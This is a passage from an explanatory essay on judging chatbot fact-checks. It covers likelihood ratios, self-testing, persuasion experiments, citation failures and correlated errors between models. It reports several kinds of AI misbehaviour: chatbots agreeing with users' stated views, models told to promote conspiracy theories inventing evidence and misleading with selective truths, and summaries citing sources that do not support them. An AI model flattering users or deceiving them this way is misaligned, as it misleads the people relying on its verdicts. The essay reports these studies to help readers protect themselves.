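Even a slight tendency to agree with the user can make a verdict much less informative. For example, an AI asked neutral questions might call 75% of false claims "false" (its hit rate) and 5% of true claims "false" (its false-alarm rate). If a fifth of its "true" verdicts change to "false" when users say they think a claim is false, the hit rate rises to 80%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 24%. The likelihood ratio for a "false" verdict then falls from 15 to about 3.3. After that verdict, a user who initially thought the claim was 50% likely to be false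 should raise that probability to only 77%, instead of 94%.

A "true" verdict from the same AI would still lower a 50% suspicion that a claim is false to about 21%, because the AI's tendency to agree can't explain a verdict that contradicts the user. Someone who has already revealed their opinion should therefore discount the AI's agreement but take its disagreement seriously.

Many people do reveal their opinion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people opened 59% of their conversations with an adviser, usually an AI, by stating their own position. The following procedure avoids this:

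1. Start a new conversation, so that earlier messages don't give away your view.
2. Say where the claim comes from and when it appeared, and leave out whether you believe it.
3. Ask for the evidence on both sides before the verdict, and offer "unclear" as a possible answer.
4. State how sure the AI should be before it gives a verdict, using the threshold that fits the stakes.
5. Ask about the opposite claim in another new conversation. If the AI says both that the pool is closing and that it is staying open, ignore both verdicts.
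6. If the matter is important, repeat the original question in a third conversation.

The fourth step won't always work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Repeating the question did at least show that the model was guessing. Getting the same answer each time is weaker evidence, since an AI can repeat a mistake, but Full Fact was still right to include consistency among its criteria.

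### What people learn from using an AI

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people discover how reliable an AI is by using it. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. For example, they had to say which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size. They got only about half of the questions right, roughly what they would have got by guessing.

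Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each question. The researchers had told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. A "mixed" adviser argued for the right answer in two of the four. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant changed their answer.

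In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, which they had been very unsure about, the helpful AI persuaded 95% of them, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. So most students still followed the unhelpful AI after seeing it get all four earlier questions wrong. They had noticed the errors, since they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

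The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody told them the correct answers. The differences between the AIs vanished, with the helpful one persuading 90%, the mixed one 88% and the unhelpful one 89%.

For the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made the last question much harder for the AI to win, by choosing the one on which the student had been right and most confident. The AI always argued for the wrong answer, even if it had been helpful until then. These are the results for students who had conversations with it:

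| | Persuaded by the helpful AI | Persuaded by the unhelpful AI |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce students' willingness to follow the AI. The difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser. Other students saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer, and far fewer of them changed their minds. With feedback, 25% did so with a helpful AI and 6% with an unhelpful one.

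An adviser's good record can also lead people into error, since the students who make up the 67% all gave up a correct answer. Their choice wasn't necessarily irrational. They had been about 95% sure on average, but across the four experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A student who knew their own confidence was this unreliable would have had good reason to side with an adviser who had just been right four times out of four.

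The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Trust in the AI apparently started high and dropped only when people saw it fail.

Results may differ somewhat outside the laboratory. The researchers didn't pay participants for correct answers and told them not to look anything up. The AI also deliberately defended false answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot makes unintentional mistakes, which may be easier or harder to notice. But everyday use resembles the experiments without feedback in the most important way, because people mostly ask about things they don't already know, and nobody tells them afterwards whether the answer was right.

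Users can easily overestimate how much evidence they get from long use of an AI, because they may not discover most of its errors. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20% of questions and the user finds out about one error in 20. After 100 questions, the user will have noticed about one of its 20 errors and may conclude that the AI is right 99% of the time. The errors users notice will also mostly be about things they can soon check by experience, such as opening hours, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the AI is on political rumours.

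General warnings are a poor substitute for feedback. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three kinds of task.

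### Testing an AI yourself

A user can create the missing feedback by asking questions whose answers they already know or can look up:

1. Choose one kind of claim, such as news about your town or rules in your profession.
2. Collect both true and false claims of that kind, and write down the answers before asking the AI anything.
3. Ask about each claim in a new conversation, with the neutral wording, and request a confidence.
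4. Count the errors on true claims and false claims separately, and keep "unclear" answers apart from both.
5. Compare the stated confidence with the share of correct answers.

A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. If the AI's true error rate is e, and the questions are independent, the chance that it answers all n of them correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for e. For 20 questions, e = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), which is about 14%. An AI with a higher error rate than that would get 20 out of 20 less than one time in 20. The same reasoning gives these upper limits, at 95% confidence, for other results:

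| Questions | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| 50 | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 6% |

If the AI makes no errors, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same limit. The limit falls below 5% only after 59 correct answers in a row.

The limits are wider for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because each depends on only some of the test claims. If 10 of the 20 claims were true and 10 were false, a perfect score is compatible with a hit rate as low as 74% and a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. At those rates, a "false" verdict has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.9 and raises a 10% suspicion that a claim is false to about 24%. A user who mainly worries that the AI will reject true news should therefore include more true claims in the test.

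Testing calibration takes even more questions, because each level of confidence needs its own set. If the AI says "90% sure" 20 times and is right 18 times, it looks perfectly calibrated, but its true accuracy at that level could be as low as 72%.

These limits apply only to questions like the ones in the test, and people who write their own tests tend to choose easy ones. Sánchez also had six leading models answer questions from a folder of invented financial documents. Some questions required two linked look-ups and others up to five. When GPT-5.6-sol had the whole folder to search, all 24 of its answers to the two-step questions were correct. From that result alone, a user would calculate an error rate of at most 12%, which is too optimistic because the 24 answers came from only eight questions asked three times each. On the five-step questions, the model was wrong a third of the time.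 Across the six models, accuracy was 92–100% on the two-step questions and 38–71% on the five-step ones.

Famous facts are especially poor test questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that appear often in their training data, such as Einstein's birthday. They estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A chatbot with search can look up many of the rarer facts, but testing it on Einstein's birthday and the capital of France would still provide almost no evidence of how well it can check a rumour from last night.

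People also can't always tell which questions are easy for an AI. In the chart quiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 93% of the questions that took two steps but only 68% of those that took one. When testing an AI, it is safer to use claims like the ones you want checked than to guess which claims are hard for it.

The best way to test the AI on new rumours is to keep a diary, writing down its verdict and confidence on the day and filling in the answer once reliable reporting settles the matter. This is slow, and some claims will never be settled, but it avoids testing the AI on stories that fact-checkers have already explained. Several people who use the same chatbot can pool their diaries, as long as they record every verdict and not just the memorable mistakes. They should start a new count when the company changes the model.

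## Judging the AI's arguments and citations

Most chatbots give reasons with each verdict, and the user can examine them immediately, whereas a record of verdicts takes months to build. Arguments come first on Goldman's list of evidence for choosing between experts, and he thinks they can justify a novice's belief in two ways.

### Direct and indirect justification

An argument justifies its conclusion directly when the hearer has good grounds for believing the premises and can see that they strongly support the conclusion. Suppose someone posts a picture of a collapsed bridge and says it fell this morning. An AI answers that this is false, because the ferry in the background is the *Marta*, which went to the scrapyard in 2019. The user can read the name on the hull and work out that a ship scrapped in 2019 could not have been there this morning. But they can't tell whether the *Marta* really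 was scrapped. If they take the AI's word for it, they are still relying on testimony, even though they followed the argument.

Goldman expects most expert arguments to leave novices in this position or a worse one. Many of the premises are esoteric. Outside simple cases like the ferry, novices also can't judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion, and they don't know what objections other experts would raise.

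A layperson can have indirect justification without judging the premises. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert appears to rebut every piece of evidence the other presents, while the other rebuts nothing. The audience may have no idea whether the rebuttals are sound, but they can reasonably infer that the first expert knows more about the subject and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this advantage in debate "dialectical superiority" and treats it as a fallible sign of expertise.

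He puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly someone answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who considers demeanour an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it, as in court cases.

A chatbot answers within seconds in fluent prose whether it is right or wrong, so its speed and fluency are almost no evidence that it is right. A detailed argument does show that the model has a lot of information about the subject, which supports the first step of the indirect inference, from a good performance to expertise. The second step, from expertise to a true conclusion, assumes that the speaker used the expertise to reach the conclusion. A barrister may know a case thoroughly and still argue for whichever side is paying. Similarly, if someone has told a chatbot which side to take, its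 knowledge of the material doesn't show that the side is right. The argument would then be useful to a novice only if true conclusions tend to get more convincing arguments than false ones.

### What changes minds in debunking dialogues

Costello, Pennycook and Rand published the best-known experiment on debunking dialogues in 2024. Rand, in *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, describes how it worked:

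1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it.
2. The AI, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. The AI argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation.
4. The participant rated the same sentence again.

Conspiracy believers' confidence in their theories fell by 21% on average after they talked with an AI, and the reduction was still there two months later. This surprised many researchers, who had thought that such people were largely immune to evidence. But it was unclear whether the cause was the AI's evidence, its politeness, its apparent neutrality or simply the fact that it was an AI.

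To find out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 Americans. In the first, 1,290 people talked to GPT-4, and the researchers changed one feature of the dialogue at a time:

| Version of the dialogue | Average drop in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
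| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants thought they were in a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Two other versions, which changed only how the researchers measured belief, produced drops of 13.3 and 10.3 points. Only the version without evidence clearly differed from the standard dialogue. In it, the AI still told people that the theory was false, but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

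The experiment was too small to show that the other features have no effect. Most versions had about 130 participants, so the researchers could expect to detect only differences of at least six or seven points from the standard dialogue. Friendliness or apparent neutrality could still contribute a few points.

The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and 903 people. A full dialogue lowered people's confidence in their theory by 14.6 points, while a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4. A single message tailored to the person's theory had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on wearing people down over several rounds. However, only 23% of those who started the full dialogue with confidence above 50 ended below 50.

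### Whether the participants deferred

These results seem to show that the AI gave people reasons instead of getting them to defer. Trust in AI made only a modest difference. When the researchers pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024, people one standard deviation below average in trust still moved by 10.7 points. In the first 2026 experiment, participants mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

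In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested deference differently, by having GPT-4o argue with 955 people and telling some of them that they were talking to an expert instead of an AI. The label made no detectable difference. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and in other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience, by about 5. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45% clearly took the speaker for a human in their comments and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding the latter didn't change the result.

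A later experiment did find that people were less persuaded when they knew they were talking to an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when participants knew it was an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have affected the comparison, although those people had started with similar beliefs. Participants also considered the AI less neutral than the supposed human. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions, or have become warier of it in general. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also reports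 that people found a model less persuasive when they had reason to think it was biased.

People may be deferring even where the label makes no difference. Participants who think they are talking to an expert can defer to the expert, and we would expect Boissin's result if people trusted an expert and an AI about equally. The result is evidence against a special deference to machines, but not against deference in general.

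The dialogues suggest that people took much of what the AI said on trust. In *Just the Facts*, the AI argued that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. A reader can judge that argument by thinking about it. The AI also claimed that the flag on the moon had a rod along its top edge, which a reader can look for in a photograph. But few people can check a government institute's figure for the temperature of some steel in the middle of a chat. Specific factual claims made up 47% of the AI's claims in the first experiment and 37% in the second. Claims that consisted mainly of reasoning, like the one about the secret, made up 4% and 16%.

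So participants could have direct justification for believing only part of what the AI wrote. For the rest, they could either believe the AI or look things up, which the experiment gave them little opportunity to do. They may have felt that the facts persuaded them, but they accepted many of those facts because the AI stated them.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that deference to machine authority may explain part of the effect, and that such experiments rarely measure how participants think the AI gets its knowledge. In the transcripts from 2024, they found participants who resisted because they considered the AI naive. One told the AI that it treated anything in writing as the truth. This participant may have been wrong about the conspiracy, but raised a sensible question about where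 the AI's facts came from.

### The same methods for false conclusions

In the debunking experiments, the AI nearly always argued for the correct view, so they can't show whether people would have resisted it if it had argued for a false one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned them an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory. In a separate check, 91% of the theories were rated false and only 2% true.

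In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the AI lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. Ordinary GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9. The difference between the two effects was not large enough to rule out chance with either version.

People's impressions of the AI were not a reliable warning either. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI 6.15 out of 10 for telling them new things, while those who heard the case against it gave 5.14. The first group also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and found it less adversarial. The second experiment had similar results. But a pooled analysis of all four experiments in the same paper reports slightly better ratings for the AI that argued against the theories, so it is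 uncertain which AI people generally prefer. All these differences are small, and nobody could reliably tell from their own rating which kind of AI they had.

Costello and colleagues used another AI to check the ordinary GPT-4o's statements, and rated 23% of its checkable claims false when it was promoting a conspiracy theory and 4.5% when it was debunking one. With around 12 or 13 checkable claims per conversation, that is roughly three false claims per conversation when promoting and one every two conversations when debunking. They conclude that people can't check the facts during the conversation.

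In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief in the theory by 11.0 points when debunking, but raised it by only 4.6 when promoting. The increase was small partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really argue for it and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

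The instruction didn't remove the effect entirely, because an AI can mislead people with true statements by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. In the most accurate quarter of the ordinary GPT-4o's conversations in favour of a conspiracy, belief still rose by 11.5 points. A user who checked every sentence in such a conversation might find few mistakes and still come away with a false belief.

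The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when promoting theories and lowered it by 17 to 25 when debunking them. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in about 16%, so belief fell by 14 points on average. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude and more than 80% for Grok and Gemini.

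The researchers told these models which side to take, so the experiments don't show that chatbots promote conspiracies when ordinary users ask them questions. But users normally can't see the instructions a company has given its chatbot, and the experiments show that they can't reliably infer those instructions from the quality of the conversation.

Corrections worked well in the first experiment. People who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy were told that it had misled them, and then talked to another AI that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But outside an experiment, nobody tells the user that the first answer was deceptive, so the user has to look for the rebuttal.

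### How much being persuaded should count

Being persuaded is therefore weak evidence that the AI is right. In the experiments, the AI shifted people's beliefs by about the same amount on average whether it was debunking or promoting, so an ordinary shift has a likelihood ratio of roughly 1. Very large shifts were somewhat more informative. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side when it was debunking, and 7% when it was promoting, a ratio of about 2.3. If the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, a shift that large would make it about 70% likely to be right.

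Someone whose confidence in a claim rises from 50% to 90% has multiplied their odds by nine. Being persuaded by the AI justifies only a small part of that increase. Facts they have checked, or evidence that this AI is usually right, must justify the rest.

Users also risk counting the same evidence twice. An AI gives good-sounding reasons for nearly all its answers, so its track record already covers answers that came with such reasons. A user who has updated on a verdict using the AI's hit rate and false-alarm rate should not update again because the explanation was convincing, unless they could verify some of the premises or someone had shown that this AI's more convincing explanations are more often correct.

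A layperson can get more out of an AI's arguments by asking it for the strongest accurate case on each side, in separate conversations. Goldman's novice learns something by comparing two experts, but one of them may simply be a better debater. When the same model writes both cases, the debating skill is the same, so a difference in strength is more likely to come from the available facts. The third experiment gives some support for this, since GPT-4o was much more persuasive against the conspiracies than for them when it had to be accurate. But each participant heard only one side, so we don't know how well people would do if they read both. A misleading case can still look strong, so it also helps to ask what each case leaves out.

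### How often citations fail

A citation can let the user check a claim they otherwise couldn't. If the AI links to a shipping register that records the *Marta*'s last voyage to the scrapyard, the user can read the entry instead of trusting the AI's account of it. They then rely on the register, which is probably a better source on the voyage than the AI.

This only works if the source supports the claim, and often it doesn't. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI-written summary for 7,583 of them. The researchers used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the text of all the pages the summary cited. About one claim in nine, 11.0%, lacked support:

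- No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims. One summary said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, which none of its sources named.
- A cited page contradicted 2.7%. A summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but its source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.
- The cited pages conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

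An unsupported claim may still be true. The researchers didn't collect text from social media or video sites, and if those sites had supported every claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would have been about 5.3%. Other pages had changed by the time the researchers opened them. Weather forecasts scored so badly for this reason that their figures mean little. Google told NPR that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages and on extra searches the user never sees. That may explain where some of the claims came from, but it doesn't help a user who can open only the listed pages.

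The errors also seem to cluster. The average summary contained about 13 claims. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, only about 22% of summaries of that length would have none. But 42% of the summaries had none, although the short ones account for some of the difference. So a user who finds one unsupported claim in an answer has reason to be more suspicious of the others.

Xu and colleagues found that source quality and summary accuracy were largely independent, so reputable sources don't guarantee an accurate summary. Health was the most accurate category in their study, with 95% of claims supported. But *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a far worse result for Google's summaries of medical questions. An automatic checker judged that the cited text supported only 47.1% of 12,175 statements that had a citation attached. The two studies used different questions and software,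 and they also measured support differently. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page on the summary's list supported it, while the medical study checked the source attached to the statement. A user who clicks the link beside a sentence is making the stricter check, and should expect it to fail more often than one time in nine.

### How to check a citation

Checking every claim would take longer than most people are willing to spend, so it makes sense to start with the one the verdict depends on:

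1. Find the premise that would change the verdict if it were false. For the bridge, it is the date on which the ferry went to the scrapyard.
2. Open the source and find the passage. Searching the page for a name or a number is usually quickest.
3. Compare the passage with the AI's claim, including who, when, where and how certain. A page about another ferry called *Marta* doesn't support the verdict, and neither does one that says the owners were considering scrapping her.
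4. See where the page got its information. If it only repeats a post or another website, follow the chain until it reaches somebody with evidence.
5. If the passage is missing or says something else, ask the AI to go back to the evidence and the sources and summarise them again.
6. If there is still no support, treat the premise as something the AI merely asserted.

The third step also catches sources that are accurate but irrelevant to the claim, like the reports of real strikes that led Grok to accept an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings as real.

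The fifth step comes from Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, who told NPR that a second attempt usually gives a better answer. He based this on experience, not measurement. The request is sensibly worded because it doesn't reveal which answer the user wants, whereas "You're wrong" does and can make some chatbots change their answer without good reason.

A failed citation check should usually change the user's mind more than a successful one. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of its verdicts on photographs. When it is right, the main source it cites supports its key premise 90% of the time. When it is wrong, the source still supports the premise 50% of the time, perhaps because the source is wrong too. If the user opens the source and finds support, the chance that the verdict is right rises from 80% to about 88%. If they find none, it falls to about 44%,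 and they should no longer accept the verdict without other evidence.

### Whether evidence and explanations help people catch errors

People do better when they can see the evidence, but they still miss many errors. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty and two short documents containing the evidence. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say the claim needed more research.

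Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the verdicts they used were right, compared with half of those they saw. Some participants also got an explanation of the verdict, or of why the AI was uncertain, but neither kind detectably changed how often they followed the AI.

The explanations led people to read less. Of the participants given one, 55–57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without one. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than the 10–28% of people who clicked on links to outside sources in earlier studies. Ordinary users probably check less than these participants did, because the documents here were one click away on the same screen and participants had up to five minutes per claim.

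The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so some participants looked for other signs of quality. Several found documents more credible because they contained statistics. Statistics are a poor sign of quality in a chatbot's answer, because chatbots can produce precise figures as easily as vague ones.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a clearer disadvantage to explanations. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, and asked them to mark each one correct or incorrect. On average, 70% of the answers were correct. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

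| What participants could read | Answers accepted | Judgments that were right | Average time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25 seconds |

The differences in overall accuracy between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance, but the groups differed widely in how many wrong answers they caught. Going by the figures, people with the whole article caught about 74% of them, people with the three paragraphs about 81%, and people with the AI explanation only about 40%. The last group still did well overall because they accepted nearly all the correct answers, and most answers were correct. All three groups were about equally confident.

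The study's design probably made the explanations more misleading than usual. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. But a user who asks a chatbot "Why is that?" after a verdict makes much the same request, and will probably get a justification whether or not the verdict is right.

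The justification may not even describe how the AI reached the verdict. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the process inside the model. If the AI called the bridge photograph old because the post resembled earlier hoaxes, it could have produced the explanation about the ferry afterwards. This doesn't matter if the user can confirm that the ferry was scrapped in 2019, since that dates the photograph however the AI reached its verdict. Otherwise, the explanation may not tell them what the verdict depended on.

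For a user in a hurry, the three paragraphs from the article are a better choice than the AI's explanation. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read the paragraphs took about eight seconds longer per judgment than people who read the explanation, but caught roughly twice the share of errors. The whole article is worth the extra time when an answer, such as a list of causes or a summary of the findings, combines several parts of it. On those answers, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the explanation. They were probably also more accurate than people with the three paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. On simple answers, such as where a study took place, what people read made little difference.

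## Counting agreement between AIs and human fact-checkers

Suppose a post says that a food company has recalled its peanut butter because of salmonella, and a chatbot rates the claim false. Many people would ask a second chatbot because that is easier than opening the first one's sources. If the second also rates the claim false, they are likely to feel more confident. Goldman lists agreement as evidence for choosing between experts, but he warns that it can have no evidential value.

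### The guru and the rumour

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who counted each follower as further support for the guru's view would be mistaken, because only the guru has thought about the question. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four picked it up uncritically from the same place. Followers who copy a guru who is usually right will usually be right too, but their agreement still adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

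Goldman proves this with the likelihood ratio. Suppose chatbots A and B both answer that the recall story is false. The ratio for the two verdicts together is the product of two factors:

- how likely A is to answer "false" if the story is false, divided by how likely A is to answer "false" if the story is true;
- how likely B is to repeat A's "false" if the story is false, divided by how likely B is to repeat it if the story is true.

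The reader has already used the first factor, the ratio for A alone, so B can change the odds only through the second. If B always copies A, the second factor is 1/1, and the odds don't change. If B repeats 80% of A's "false" verdicts when A is right and 80% when A is wrong, the factor is 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls a source like this a non-discriminating reflector.

B's agreement therefore counts only if B is more likely to repeat A's verdict when that verdict is right than when it is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. B may reach its verdict by a separate route, like a second eyewitness, or it may start from A's reasons but look for objections that A missed. A user who pastes A's answer into B and asks whether it is right hopes for the second. But some chatbots tend to agree with whatever view the user presents, so it is safer to ask B the original question without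 mentioning A.

### Coady's objection

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) replies that Goldman's principle is "not in general true". Alves and Posselt explain his objection with the example of a weather forecast in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather, but they may have chosen that meteorologist for a good record. If so, their agreement is evidence that the meteorologist is worth believing.

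The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose the reader thinks chatbot A is equally likely to be good or to answer at random. A good chatbot has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Starting from even odds, A's verdict of "false" makes the recall story 65% likely to be false. Then a careful friend who knows nothing about food safety repeats A's verdict. If the friend would repeat a good chatbot's verdict 90% of the time but a random one's only 30% of the time, the probability rises to 72.5%.

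Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* that the friend's agreement is informative because it reveals that the friend has judged A to be reliable. If the reader already knew that the friend trusts A and repeats all its answers, that trust would still be a reason to believe A, but hearing the friend repeat this particular answer would add nothing. For Barnett, one opinion depends completely on a second if someone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. This can be true without any copying. If millions of people use the same 90% reliable method to tell the sex of a chicken, and never misapply it, their unanimous answer is still only 90% likely to be right. Likewise, a hundred people who report the same answer from the same chatbot provide little more evidence than one.

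The objection doesn't refute Goldman's proof, because the careful friend isn't a non-discriminating reflector. For a reader who is unsure about A, the friend is more likely to repeat a right verdict than a wrong one, since a right verdict is more likely to have come from a good chatbot. But Coady is right that relying on someone else doesn't automatically make an opinion worthless. Before counting a second source, a user can ask whether that source would probably have answered differently if the first had been wrong.

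### Two sources with known error rates

Suppose fact-checkers A and B each label 80% of false claims and 20% of true claims "false", and the reader starts at even odds. One "false" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4, which makes the claim 80% likely to be false. If their errors are independent, a second "false" verdict multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16:1, or about 94%. If B always copies A, the probability stays at 80%.

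For an intermediate case, suppose B copies A half the time and otherwise judges independently. When the claim is false, B repeats A's "false" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. When the claim is true, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The second verdict therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is false by only 1.5, to 6:1, or a probability of about 86%.

| Share of verdicts B copies | Chance the claim is false after two "false" verdicts | After "false" from A and "true" from B | How often A and B disagree |
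|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 50% | 32% |
| Half | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| Nine in ten | 81% | 50% | 3% |
| All | 80% | cannot happen | never |

In this example, the share that B copies is also the correlation between the two sources' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. We can therefore use measured error correlations from real models, whose errors can be correlated even if the models don't copy one another.

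### How often models make the same mistakes

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't reveal shared errors, because accurate sources often agree even when they have nothing else in common. Researchers therefore examine the cases where models are wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So as chatbots improve, a second one may become less useful for catching the first one's remaining mistakes.

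The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. This makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes under the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of models and r is the correlation. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included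 many questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are debatable, but even on the questions with a clear human consensus, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 votes. In the two-source example, a correlation of 0.39 would make the claim about 87% likely to be false after both sources rated it false.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes the test most like fact-checking, in which 15 models with downloadable weights judged the same true and false statements. When a typical pair of models both accepted a statement about a simple fact, such as which of two numbers is larger, the statement was false less than 3% of the time. On three harder sets of statements, the figure was between 8% and 37%.

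Adding many more models doesn't remove the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, so no method of voting or choosing among their answers could have got those right.

The overlap also extends to predictions, which matters for rumours about future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Events that surprise everyone will produce some correlation in any group, but because the human correlations are so much lower, such events probably don't fully explain the correlation among the models.

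### Why the errors overlap

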